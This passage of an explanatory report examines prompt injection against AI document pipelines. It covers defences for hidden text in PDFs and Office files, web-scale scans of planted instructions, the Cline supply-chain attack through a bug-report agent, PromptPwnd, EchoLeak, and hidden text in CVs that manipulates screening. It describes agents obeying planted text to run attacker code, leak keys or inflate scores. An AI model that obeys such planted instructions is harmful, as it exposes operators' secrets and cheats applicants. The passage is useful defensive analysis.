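An operator who wants to keep the extracted text can check it against the page. A basic version of this check, which renders each page as an image and runs character recognition on it, took Liu and Ming more than 20 seconds per PDF. At that rate, the insurer's 100,000 files a month would keep one computer busy for about 23 days. Most claims are probably shorter than the academic papers in their test, so the check would be practical for an insurer. Having a vision model read every page costs more, roughly 100 times as much as plain text extraction by Li's estimate.

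Gemini's web assistant resisted all 25 PDF gaps when Liu and Ming sent documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, apparently because it was reading images of the pages. At 120 pages, 21 of the gaps worked. Liu and Ming suspect that the service switches to text extraction for long documents to save money. It did not warn users of the change. An attacker could get past this kind of protection by adding pages.

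Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that looks for the file structures behind the gaps without drawing the page. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per PDF and caught all 25 of their own examples, but they had written its rules for those gaps. It flagged nearly 7% of ordinary academic papers because of how their fonts were stored, and all 30 that they inspected were harmless. They recommend using it to choose which files need the slower check.

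Comparing the extracted text with the page won't catch an instruction planted in plain sight. If a claimant types one into the "description of damage" box, the text matches the page, so protection has to come from the model's resistance to such instructions or from limits on what the model can do.

### Prism

Li's defence, Prism, covers Office files and avoids rendering the page where it can. The Office specification determines most of what a person sees, including which text is hidden and how a number appears. Prism reads the file, removes what the normal view hides, applies the number formats and puts back the headers and footers that other extractors drop. The model then receives this reconstruction instead of the usual extracted text.

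This takes about half a millisecond per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown. Some things, such as the position of a floating text box, depend on the program that displays the file. For those, Prism draws the document with two separate engines, has a vision model read both images, and flags the passage if the two readings differ. This slower step takes about 12 seconds. Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and almost all presentations need it. If all 100,000 of the insurer's files were Word documents, the slower step would take one computer about three days a month.

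Prism recovered the human view in all five attacks. Li then made 28 more attack documents that varied the wording, the figures and the hiding place. Three models answered questions about these documents. All 84 answers were wrong with ordinary extraction, and all 84 were right with Prism. Li also used Prism to check 193 harmless files by comparing its reconstruction with another extractor's output. This flagged five files, several of which contained real differences, such as text outside the visible area of a slide.

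Prism's coverage is less complete than these scores suggest. Of the 19 channels that expose invisible text, the fast step blocked all nine in Word and Excel. The other ten are in PowerPoint, which the fast step doesn't yet support. It also misses chart text and print headers in Excel. In a separate test, text half a point high, too small to read, got past both the fast step and a version of the slow step that read the text layer of a converted PDF. Prism's actual slow step reads an image, which might solve this, but Li has not tested it on such text. The vision model in that step also reads any visible text, so a sender could plant an instruction to try to influence its transcription.

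The insurer would need something else for PDFs and photographs, which Prism does not handle and which probably make up most of its claims.

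## How common are planted instructions, and what does volume do to the odds?

Outsiders can't search an insurer's inbox for planted instructions, so most of the public evidence on how common they are comes from the web. Two large scans published in 2026 found planted instructions on a tiny fraction of pages, and most of the instructions were crude. That is the background risk for a pipeline that reads whatever it comes across. But someone who targets a particular pipeline can send many files, and their odds of success depend on how similar the attempts are.

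### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues took most of their pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They processed about half of its October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (server names such as www.example.com). They also took 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, search engines for machines connected to the internet.

The researchers searched for phrases because running a machine-learning detector over that many pages would have cost too much. They collected known wordings from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then substituted synonyms to produce a list of 3,963 phrases. They used the Aho–Corasick algorithm to search for all of them in a single pass through the text.

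The search returned 31,206 candidates. Many came from pages about prompt injection, such as tutorials and news articles, so two reviewers separated real instructions from descriptions of them. They grouped matches with the same wording, context and position on the page so they could judge each repeated text once. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends before the page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. Elsewhere, they asked whether the text functioned as an instruction to a machine.

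They confirmed 15,387 instructions, 12,075 of them in Common Crawl. Those 12,075 were on 9,676 pages but only 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. The wording was also concentrated, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions. Of the 309 other templates they identified, 144 appeared only once. The most common template, which asked for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

Most of the instructions were invisible to human visitors. About 70% were in places a browser never displays, such as headers and comments, and site owners had hidden many of the rest with styling. The instructions also tended to stay in place. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of those from a year earlier already contained an instruction.

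The table gives the apparent purposes. Some instructions had more than one, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the system | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Override the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
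| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but their host counts imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts had both kinds. Many owners who wanted to keep models away from their material apparently tried to do so by spoiling the models' output.

### How often models obeyed

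To test whether these instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 distinct ones at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They gave each model every page in four forms, making 5,200 runs, and read all the answers.

| Form of the page | What the model received | Instruction followed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, with the HTML code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
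| Snapshot | A structured outline of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's code, including comments and styling | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The whole server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Three small models reading plain text followed the planted instructions in 8% of runs (about 24 of 300), the highest rate in the study. On the same input, the other groups of models followed 2.4% to 3.4% of them.

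Khodayari and colleagues think page structure helps because it shows the model where a sentence came from. An order inside a comment or an invisible element looks out of place, but once software removes the code, the same order reads like any other sentence on the page. An extractor that outputs plain text has the same effect.

HTML and raw responses are long, and some models ran out of room before they could answer, which complicates the comparison. Khodayari and colleagues warn against counting those failures as resistance. Excluding them raises the rates only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, so they don't seem to explain most of the gap. But the small models failed most often, and they were also the most likely to obey.

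### Google's scan

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each contain two to three billion pages. The researchers first searched for common phrases, then used Google's Gemini model to judge the intent of each match and whether it fitted the rest of the document, and people checked the results. As in the other study, most of the initial matches were harmless, and many were educational material about prompt injection.

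The researchers found pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests for AI systems to stay away, and some instructions meant to help, such as a request to add useful context to a summary. One site tried to send AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. A small group of instructions was malicious, written to steal data or delete a user's files, but even these mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google found no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale.

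Google repeated the scan on different editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Growth at that pace would triple the number in a year, but a change over three months is weak evidence of a trend. Google didn't publish the counts behind the percentage, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or thousands. In the other study, the categories closest to Google's malicious one are data extraction and destructive commands, which make up about 1% of the instructions.

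Neither study shows an organised campaign. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint, in their own search, took templates shared across domains as a sign of organised tooling. That is possible, but people also copy text from one another, and one operator can run many hosts. Khodayari and colleagues found one template on 1,018 hosts and one unusual header on 1,017. Such close counts look more like the result of one piece of software or one company's servers than of a thousand separate decisions.

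### What both scans miss

Both scans began with known phrases, so they would miss an instruction in new wording. They could also have missed instructions that were written to sound like an ordinary note from the operator, written in a language other than English, or placed inside an image. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of instructions openly told the model to abandon its task, but this may partly reflect their search phrases, many of which were orders of that kind.

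Common Crawl also leaves out pages that require a login, including most social media. A site can show a planted instruction only to AI agents and send a harmless page to everyone else, including the archive's crawler. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

Neither scan covers emails, CVs, claims or anything else that people send privately, which is the more serious gap for a pipeline that receives files directly. A low rate on the web is therefore weak evidence about a company's own inbox.

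### Ten million web pages

The measurements allow a rough estimate for a pipeline that does read the web. About 9,700 affected pages in 1.2 billion is roughly 8 per million, so 10 million similar pages would include about 80 with a planted instruction. On average, a model would follow about 0.2 of them at the lowest measured rate (0.2%), about 6 at the highest (8%), and about 3 at the average rate for plain text.

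Most of those cases would result in a spoiled summary. At most ten of the affected pages contained requests for data, fewer than one per 100 million pages searched.

The pages are also unevenly spread. The 9,676 pages were on 285 hosts, an average of 34 each, so one crawl of 10 million pages might include almost none while another includes several hundred from a single site. Roughly half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, which lowers the estimate for the many pipelines that discard headers. Counting the instructions that the phrase search missed would raise the estimate by an unknown amount.

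The rarity of planted instructions also makes screening harder, since a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 100,000 false alarms while searching for those 80 real cases.

### A hundred attempts at 1%

A targeted attacker chooses how many files to send. If each file has a probability *p* of success, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

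1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At *p* = 1%, the attacker has a better than even chance after 69 files and a 63% chance after 100.

| Success rate per file | 10 files | 100 files | 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker who sends ten times as many files can thus cancel a tenfold improvement in the model's resistance.

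### Why the attempts are not independent

The formula would suit a thousand claims handlers who occasionally make mistakes independently of one another, but copies of one language model are much more alike. If fifty companies use the same model and receive the same file, the same learned numbers process it each time. The companies' instructions differ, and most systems add some randomness when choosing each word, but a text that exploits a weakness in one copy is likely to exploit it in the others.

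Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models with planted instructions. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. About 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model.

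When a selection of the successful attacks was rerun, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, one success therefore raises a particular text's estimated chance of working from 0.5% to 50% or more.

Attacks also carried over between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries against the other models. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One participant submitted 63 versions of a single template, with only minor changes between them, and the template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Using several suppliers' models therefore gives less protection than it seems to, at least against an attacker who can beat the best of them. The contestants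 could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated these figures.

Attempts can also be too similar to each other to help the attacker. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document on the model's safety and abilities, reports tests of this in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario. The table compares the number of scenarios where at least one attempt worked with the number the formula predicts from the average success rate. These results were measured without Anthropic's dedicated filters for planted instructions.

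| Model and type of task | Success per attempt | Scenarios breached | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5, computer use | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

In the third row, all five successful attempts were in the same scenario. Some scenarios gave way repeatedly and others never did, so an average rate describes neither kind well. (Other safety filters passed some of the Opus 5 and Fable 5 requests to an older model, which may add to the unevenness, but all of Sonnet 5's coding requests went to Sonnet 5.)

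An older result shows the same thing even more clearly. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached that level by the eighth.

The formula is more accurate for a few varied attempts. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of 1,804 attacks, 0.4% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 5, and 15 attempts raised the attacker's chance of success to 4.8%. The formula predicts 5.8% for 15 attempts.

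There is a general reason why the formula comes out too high. Suppose the success rate *q* differs from one target to another and has an average of *p*. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts on a randomly chosen target is

1 − E[(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>],

where E means the average over targets. Because (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> is a convex function of *q*, this can't exceed 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

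In an extreme case, a payload always works on 1% of systems and never works on the rest. An attacker who sends it 100 times to one system has a 1% chance of any success, compared with 63% if each attempt had an independent 1% chance. But if the payload works, all 100 attempts succeed, so the expected number of successes is one in either case. Correlation makes a breach less likely but a large breach more likely, which is worse for an operator who could absorb one bad payment but not a hundred.

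### What a run of failures is worth

The same reasoning limits what an operator can learn from a record with no successful attacks. If attempts were independent, about 300 failures in a row would give 95% confidence that the success rate was below 1%. But 300 copies of one payload are closer to a single test, repeated to average out the model's randomness. Their failure shows that this payload rarely works, but provides little evidence about a different one.

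A pipeline's clean record on web traffic is misleading because a few templates account for most of the known planted instructions. A pipeline that has resisted a thousand of them has probably processed only a few dozen different texts, most of them crude. If it visits the same sites every month, it will also keep processing the same pages.

### Retries, feedback and the missing reader

The formula's upper limit holds only if the attacker doesn't improve between attempts. In the competition, contestants could see how a model responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Successes against several models rose faster after a few thousand attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that contestants had found methods that worked and were reusing them.

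Practice made a large difference in Anthropic's tests too. Gray Swan, which built the automated attacker and ran the competition, produced a stronger version by training it for longer on more varied attacks. The success rate per attempt against Opus 5 in the same 40 coding scenarios rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Both versions had trained on the scenarios used to test them, an advantage that Anthropic says real attackers typically lack. The comparison still shows that *p* depends on the attacker's preparation as well as on the model.

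A pipeline gives outsiders less feedback than a competition does, but someone who sends several versions of a file can still compare the outcomes. How easily they can do this depends on the channel. One person can send a hundred emails or CVs under different names with little effort, but to file a hundred insurance claims they would need policies and plausible accidents.

With few files, a person would probably notice many failed attempts and some successful ones. The most common planted instruction on the web replaces the summary with random numbers, which any reader would notice. At high volume, the output may go straight into a database unread. The contest's concealment rule covers the harder case, in which the reply looks normal and the only evidence is in a long record of the agent's actions.

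Anthropic notes that repeated attempts also raise the attacker's risk of detection. A hundred near-copies of one CV are easier to spot than a single altered one, but only if the operator compares the files with each other instead of just checking each one separately.

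## What has happened when a pipeline could act on what it read?

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular AI coding tool. It was online for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads. The intruder probably got in through a bug report that an AI agent had read three weeks earlier. This was a real attack, meaning that someone acted against a live system without its owner's permission. Most other public cases are demonstrations, in which researchers show that an attack works and tell the supplier about the flaw. They often use a private copy of the system.

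### A bot that read every bug report

Cline works inside a programmer's code editor or from the command line, and its makers had recently celebrated five million installs. They keep its source code on the code-hosting site GitHub, where anyone with an account can file a bug report. On 21 December 2025, they added an agent to analyse each new report and reply to it. Khan (2026), the security researcher who found the flaw, says in *Clinejection* that the aim was to reduce the maintainers' workload.

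The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the surrounding software put the title of each bug report straight into its prompt. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that any GitHub user could start the agent by filing a report, and that the agent could run commands on the computer it was using. Cline had limited the agent by running it on a temporary computer and letting it read the source code but not change it. According to Khan, the only secret the agent could reach directly was the key Cline used to pay for Claude.

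But the agent shared a build cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. A build cache stores files so that automated jobs don't have to fetch or build them again. The nightly job loaded software from this cache and also held Cline's publishing tokens, which are secret strings that let anyone who has them publish software in Cline's name.

The table follows the chain Khan described, from a stranger's bug report to an official release.

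| Step | Privilege that made it possible |
|---|---|
| A stranger's bug report reaches the agent | Any GitHub user could start the agent |
| The agent runs code the stranger chose | The agent could run commands |
| That code puts altered files in the build cache | The agent's job could write to the shared cache |
| The nightly job runs the altered files | The job loaded software from the same cache |
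| The stranger obtains the publishing tokens | The nightly job held the tokens and could send data out |
| The stranger publishes an official version | Tokens for test versions also worked for main versions |

Removing any one of these privileges would have stopped the chain or reduced the damage. A later section covers which of them such a pipeline should have.

The cache privilege was easy to miss because a list of the job's permissions would not have revealed it. The agent's job had no permission to delete or overwrite files already in the cache. However, GitHub discards old files when a cache is full, and since a policy change in November 2025 it had done so immediately instead of once a day. An intruder could therefore displace the legitimate files by filling the cache.

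The job that published Cline's main versions did not use the cache, and Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve those releases. But someone who stole a token from the nightly job could skip the approval and publish a main version directly. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie tokens to a publisher, so one token covers all of that publisher's products. On npm, the registry that distributes the command-line program, Cline used a single package for test and main versions, so a token that could publish one could also publish the other.

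Khan tried the first part of the chain on his own copy of the project, and Claude ran his code in every attempt. In the public competition described earlier, only about 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded, but contestants there usually had to hide the attack as well. Khan's request also resembled a routine part of the agent's job, and Claude had no chance to inspect the code before it ran.

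### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported the flaw through GitHub's private channel on 1 January 2026 and emailed Cline's security address the same day. He emailed a developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed the security address again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, so the delay had little to do with the difficulty of the fix.

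By then, someone else had already tried the attack. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched a public archive of GitHub activity and found a bug report from 28 January with a planted instruction in its title. The account that filed it had a name chosen to look like one of GitHub's own. Five minutes later, the same account closed the report and changed the title to "user error". A maintainer who saw it later would have had little reason to investigate, but the agent processed reports as soon as they arrived.

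Khan also noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces left by a tool he had published for testing attacks on build caches, so he concluded that someone had apparently tampered with Cline's cache.

Cline started replacing its publishing tokens on 9 February. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working tokens for npm and one of the marketplaces, and Khan passed the warning on. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens and found no unauthorised releases. But staff had deleted the wrong npm token. The management page they then checked showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one, which was still active.

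At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, flagged the release 14 minutes later. Likhith (2026) explains in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that Cline's automated process had published earlier versions with a cryptographic record of their origin, while someone had published this one by hand from a user account, without such a record. Cline released a clean version at 19:23. StepSecurity reported 4,000 downloads in between, but this doesn't mean 4,000 people downloaded it, because automated build systems download packages too.

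The only change in the unauthorised version was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline says that OpenClaw poses no security risk and that no one accessed user data. Likhith considers it dangerous to install without consent because it can run commands, read files and stay active in the background. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), rated the overall impact as low because the script did not install or start OpenClaw's background service. If Plate is right, most of the danger Likhith describes required a further step by the user. But the intruder could have used the same token to publish something much more harmful.

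### What is known about the intruder's route

Cline's account shows that strangers could plant instructions for its agent for 50 days, that this could expose the publishing tokens, and that someone used an exposed token on 17 February. It attributes the release to "a third party" but doesn't explain how that party got the token. Khan calls the agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" the agent.

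Bargury goes further. Using Raptor, a security tool built on Claude Code, he attributed both the theft and the release, with "high" confidence, to the account that filed the January bug report. The archive is good evidence that the report existed and of when it arrived. The rest is inference, but it is reasonable because the attack would have yielded the kind of token the intruder later used, the nightly jobs began to fail within days, and someone then claimed to have the tokens. But neither Bargury's report nor Cline's includes a log of the agent acting on that bug report or of the token leaving the nightly job.

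Bargury also suspects that the intruder was a bug hunter who wanted to demonstrate the flaw. The release did no obvious damage, and the same account had recently probed a test project where the software company New Relic invites people to look for flaws. That may have been the motive, but a researcher with only that aim could have stopped well before putting unrequested software on strangers' computers.

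The planted bug report arrived 27 days after Khan first warned Cline and 12 days before he published his article. If the attacker got in through that bug report, the article did not give them the method, and a prompt response to Khan's private warning would have closed the route in time. His testing may have revealed the method, however, because he ran his experiments on a public copy of the project, and Bargury found that the text of the January bug report closely followed them.

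### PromptPwnd and other bug-report bots

Cline's mistake followed a pattern that the security company Aikido had already named PromptPwnd. BeyondMachines published an advisory about it, *PromptPwnd* (2025), on 6 December, 15 days before Cline added its agent. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes the pattern as automated jobs that put text from outsiders into the prompt of an agent with secret keys and tools for changing a project. Aikido found the pattern at five or more Fortune 500 companies.

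Its most detailed example is a demonstration against the project for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Google used an agent to sort the project's bug reports. This agent had a much narrower set of tools than Cline's, for viewing, editing and commenting on reports, but it also had access to keys for Gemini, Google Cloud and GitHub. Aikido made a private copy of the project with test keys and filed a report containing a planted instruction. The agent then wrote the keys into the report's text. On the real project, any visitor could have read them. Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's disclosure.

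An agent can therefore cause a serious leak without being able to run arbitrary commands. Google's agent had access to a secret and could write on a public page, which was enough. An insurer could make the same mistake by letting its agent read policy records and post messages on a claim where the claimant can read them.

By default, the versions of these agents built on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run only for people who already have permission to change the project. They were vulnerable only if an operator turned that protection off and, for Codex, also weakened another safety setting. An operator might open an agent to everyone because one that sorts bug reports from the public is not much use if the public can't trigger it. Daelman reports that with the Claude protection off, an attacker could almost always get a powerful GitHub token. Keeping the attacker's text out of the original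 prompt didn't prevent this, because Claude could fetch the text with its tools.

The five companies Aikido identified had the flaw, but Daelman doesn't say that anyone attacked them, and he notes that only some of the automated jobs had a confirmed route for an attack. Aikido sells software that scans for this kind of mistake. CyberScoop attributes to Daelman the claim that this was the first evidence of the problem in real software projects. The Gemini CLI test is solid evidence that the attack can work, but it doesn't show how many projects are exposed.

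Later demonstrations found related weaknesses in products from larger companies. In mid-2026, the security company Noma tested GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a service for running agents on software projects. Levi's *GitLost* reports that an outsider could post a bug report in an organisation's public project and silently extract data from its private ones. The attack was possible because the agent that read the bug report also had access to the private projects.

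In November 2026, nine months after the Cline attack, Worty and Madder of the security company Depi published a similar attack chain against OpenAI's Codex project in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026). They started with an agent that labels bug reports and worked through a shared cache towards the published Codex package. Unlike Khan, they also had to escape from a sandbox, which made the attack harder but did not close the route from a public bug report to the release process.

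### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak vulnerability affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that many companies use for office work. Copilot answers employees' questions using passages it retrieves from the company's own data. That data can include email, so an outsider can add text to it by sending a message. The research group Aim Labs demonstrated that one email could make Copilot leak data without the recipient clicking on anything.

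*Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended form of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. In the usual version, a planted instruction makes the model find private data and write it into the address of a link. Clicking the link sends the data to the attacker's server. EchoLeak needed no click, and it used two of Copilot's privileges, its access to the employee's private data and the ability of its answers to trigger a request to an outside server.

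Microsoft had tried to prevent this. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack combined several bypasses, including one for a classifier meant to detect planted instructions and another for a rule that removed links. An operator relying on either protection would have been exposed.

Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft completed the fix in May. The finding became public on 11 June, with a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own side, so customers had nothing to install.

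No customer is known to have suffered a loss. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no evidence of malicious use, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data. Microsoft is in the best position to know, but outsiders can't check its records. The flaw also remained unfixed for about four months after Aim Labs reported it.

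### An internal AI tool in the Binance theft

The largest real attack of late 2026 to involve a victim's own AI tool was the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, but it is a poor example of a planted instruction. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were.

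In September, someone posing as an employer contacted another engineer and eventually sent him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to attack the service that authorises payments. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted.

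The malicious files in this attack deceived people, and Binance's published account describes no file that gave instructions to a model. The attackers were already inside the company when they used the AI tool. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that none of the attack's other steps needed a model. He considers this the first large incident on public record in which attackers used a victim's own AI tools.

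The theft does matter for an operator deciding what an internal agent should have access to. The insurer's agent, for example, can search every customer's policy, so an intruder who takes over a claims handler's computer might be able to search them all through the agent. Screening incoming claims for planted instructions would not help, because the request would come from a real employee's account.

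### Why so few real attacks are public

Of these cases, Cline is the only real attack in which a planted instruction probably made a pipeline do something harmful. Attackers also planted instructions in the cryptocurrency websites that Mascellino reported and in the UAC-0099 malware, but finding that text doesn't establish that any agent obeyed it or that anyone lost money.

Demonstrations are much more common. *AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. A later section covers another demonstration, a Word document that copies its own planted text. Headlines can obscure the difference. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their full title because it worked on a commercial product, and Aikido described PromptPwnd as a "real-world demonstration" after tests on a private copy.

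The imbalance partly reflects who has a reason to publish. Researchers gain recognition and security companies gain customers by announcing attacks that work. A company that loses data often has reason to keep quiet, and a criminal with a working method has even more. A large number of demonstrations is therefore good evidence that pipelines are vulnerable, but weak evidence of how often criminals exploit them. Demonstrations can also lead companies to fix flaws, as Google and Microsoft did after researchers reported theirs.

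The Cline attack was also unusually easy for outsiders to investigate. Cline's bug reports and build records were public, an independent archive kept the deleted report, and a monitoring company could compare the unauthorised release with earlier ones. Even so, nobody has publicly proved how the intruder got the token. Without the archive, the attack might have been recorded as an ordinary case of stolen credentials.

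An insurer's claims are private, so outsiders could not investigate them in the same way. If a planted instruction changed the account number on a payment, staff would probably treat the loss as ordinary fraud or a clerical error. They would find the cause only if they had kept the original file and a record of how the agent handled it, and thought to check both.

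## What harm is possible when the model can only read and report?

Cline's agent could run commands, and Google's could write on a public page. Removing those tools would have stopped the attacks, but the recruiter's CV pipeline never had any such tools. A candidate who raises their own score into the top twenty can still get an interview, at the expense of the candidate who drops to twenty-first place. Nothing in the displaced candidate's own file explains why they lost the interview.

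A planted instruction can still change the answer when the format is restricted. If the software accepts only a whole number from 1 to 10, the instruction can leak very little, but it can still push the model to give the candidate a 10, which the software will accept as valid. Similarly, it can push a malware scanner to answer "safe".

### Hidden text in real CVs

Recruiters rely on the scores, and some candidates try to change them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software extracts but a reader can't see (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). Their detector flagged 2,030, about 1%. The hiring platform Greenhouse also estimated 1% for the first half of 2025, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). The staffing company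 ManpowerGroup reported roughly 10% for the CVs it scans with AI, but told The Independent that the share of all its CVs was probably in single digits.

More than 90% of the CVs that Zhang and colleagues flagged contained no instruction. The hidden text in these CVs instead listed skills, fictitious experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Some date from 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, so the likely target was keyword-matching software. The reported shares imply that only about 140 of the CVs, or one in 1,400, contained a planted instruction.

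In the dataset that covers the longest period, the share with hidden text was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that candidates have become more afraid of getting caught.

The evidence on whether hidden text changes real hiring decisions is anecdotal. The Star describes a graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts. Another applicant received five invitations within days, but at least one recruiter found the text and rejected him. People whose hidden text did nothing have less reason to talk to a reporter. Recruiters in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* say these tricks don't influence hiring software.

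### What one sentence does to a ranking

Controlled tests show that text added to a CV can sway some models that rank candidates. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten synthetic CVs for an IT support job, then added one sentence to one CV. The sentence either praised the candidate or instructed the model to treat them as the best. The study used one pool in which all ten candidates had five years of experience and another in which half had ten years and half had five.

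| Model | Added sentence | Places gained among equals | Places gained by a less experienced candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Ten equal candidates have an average rank of 5.5, so a gain of about four places puts the altered CV at or near the top. In the mixed pool, a less experienced candidate should rank around eighth without the instruction. With DeepSeek, the instruction therefore moved that candidate past nearly everyone with twice the experience.

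The advantage shrank as more candidates used the same sentence, and with DeepSeek it was close to zero once about 80% of them did. Real applicant pools are far below that share. If 1% of CVs contain hidden text, a cheating candidate will usually have few rivals doing the same, which is when the trick worked best.

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested more models on real LinkedIn profiles. Each model sorted candidates into three categories, from no match to strong match, and an attack succeeded if it moved the candidate up at least one category. Attacks on GPT-5 mini succeeded about 95% of the time on its lowest reasoning setting but only 17% to 26% of the time on a high one, depending on where the attack text was placed. An operator who turns reasoning down to save money on a large volume of CVs could lose much of the model's resistance.

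The success rate also depended on the kind of text. Hidden keywords, the most common trick in real CVs, were one of the weaker tricks in this test. On four small models or settings, they succeeded 9% to 23% of the time, while text claiming that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements succeeded 49% to 81% of the time.

Planted instructions can also distort exam grading. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), one such instruction raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27 when the grading prompt had no protection against it.

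### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

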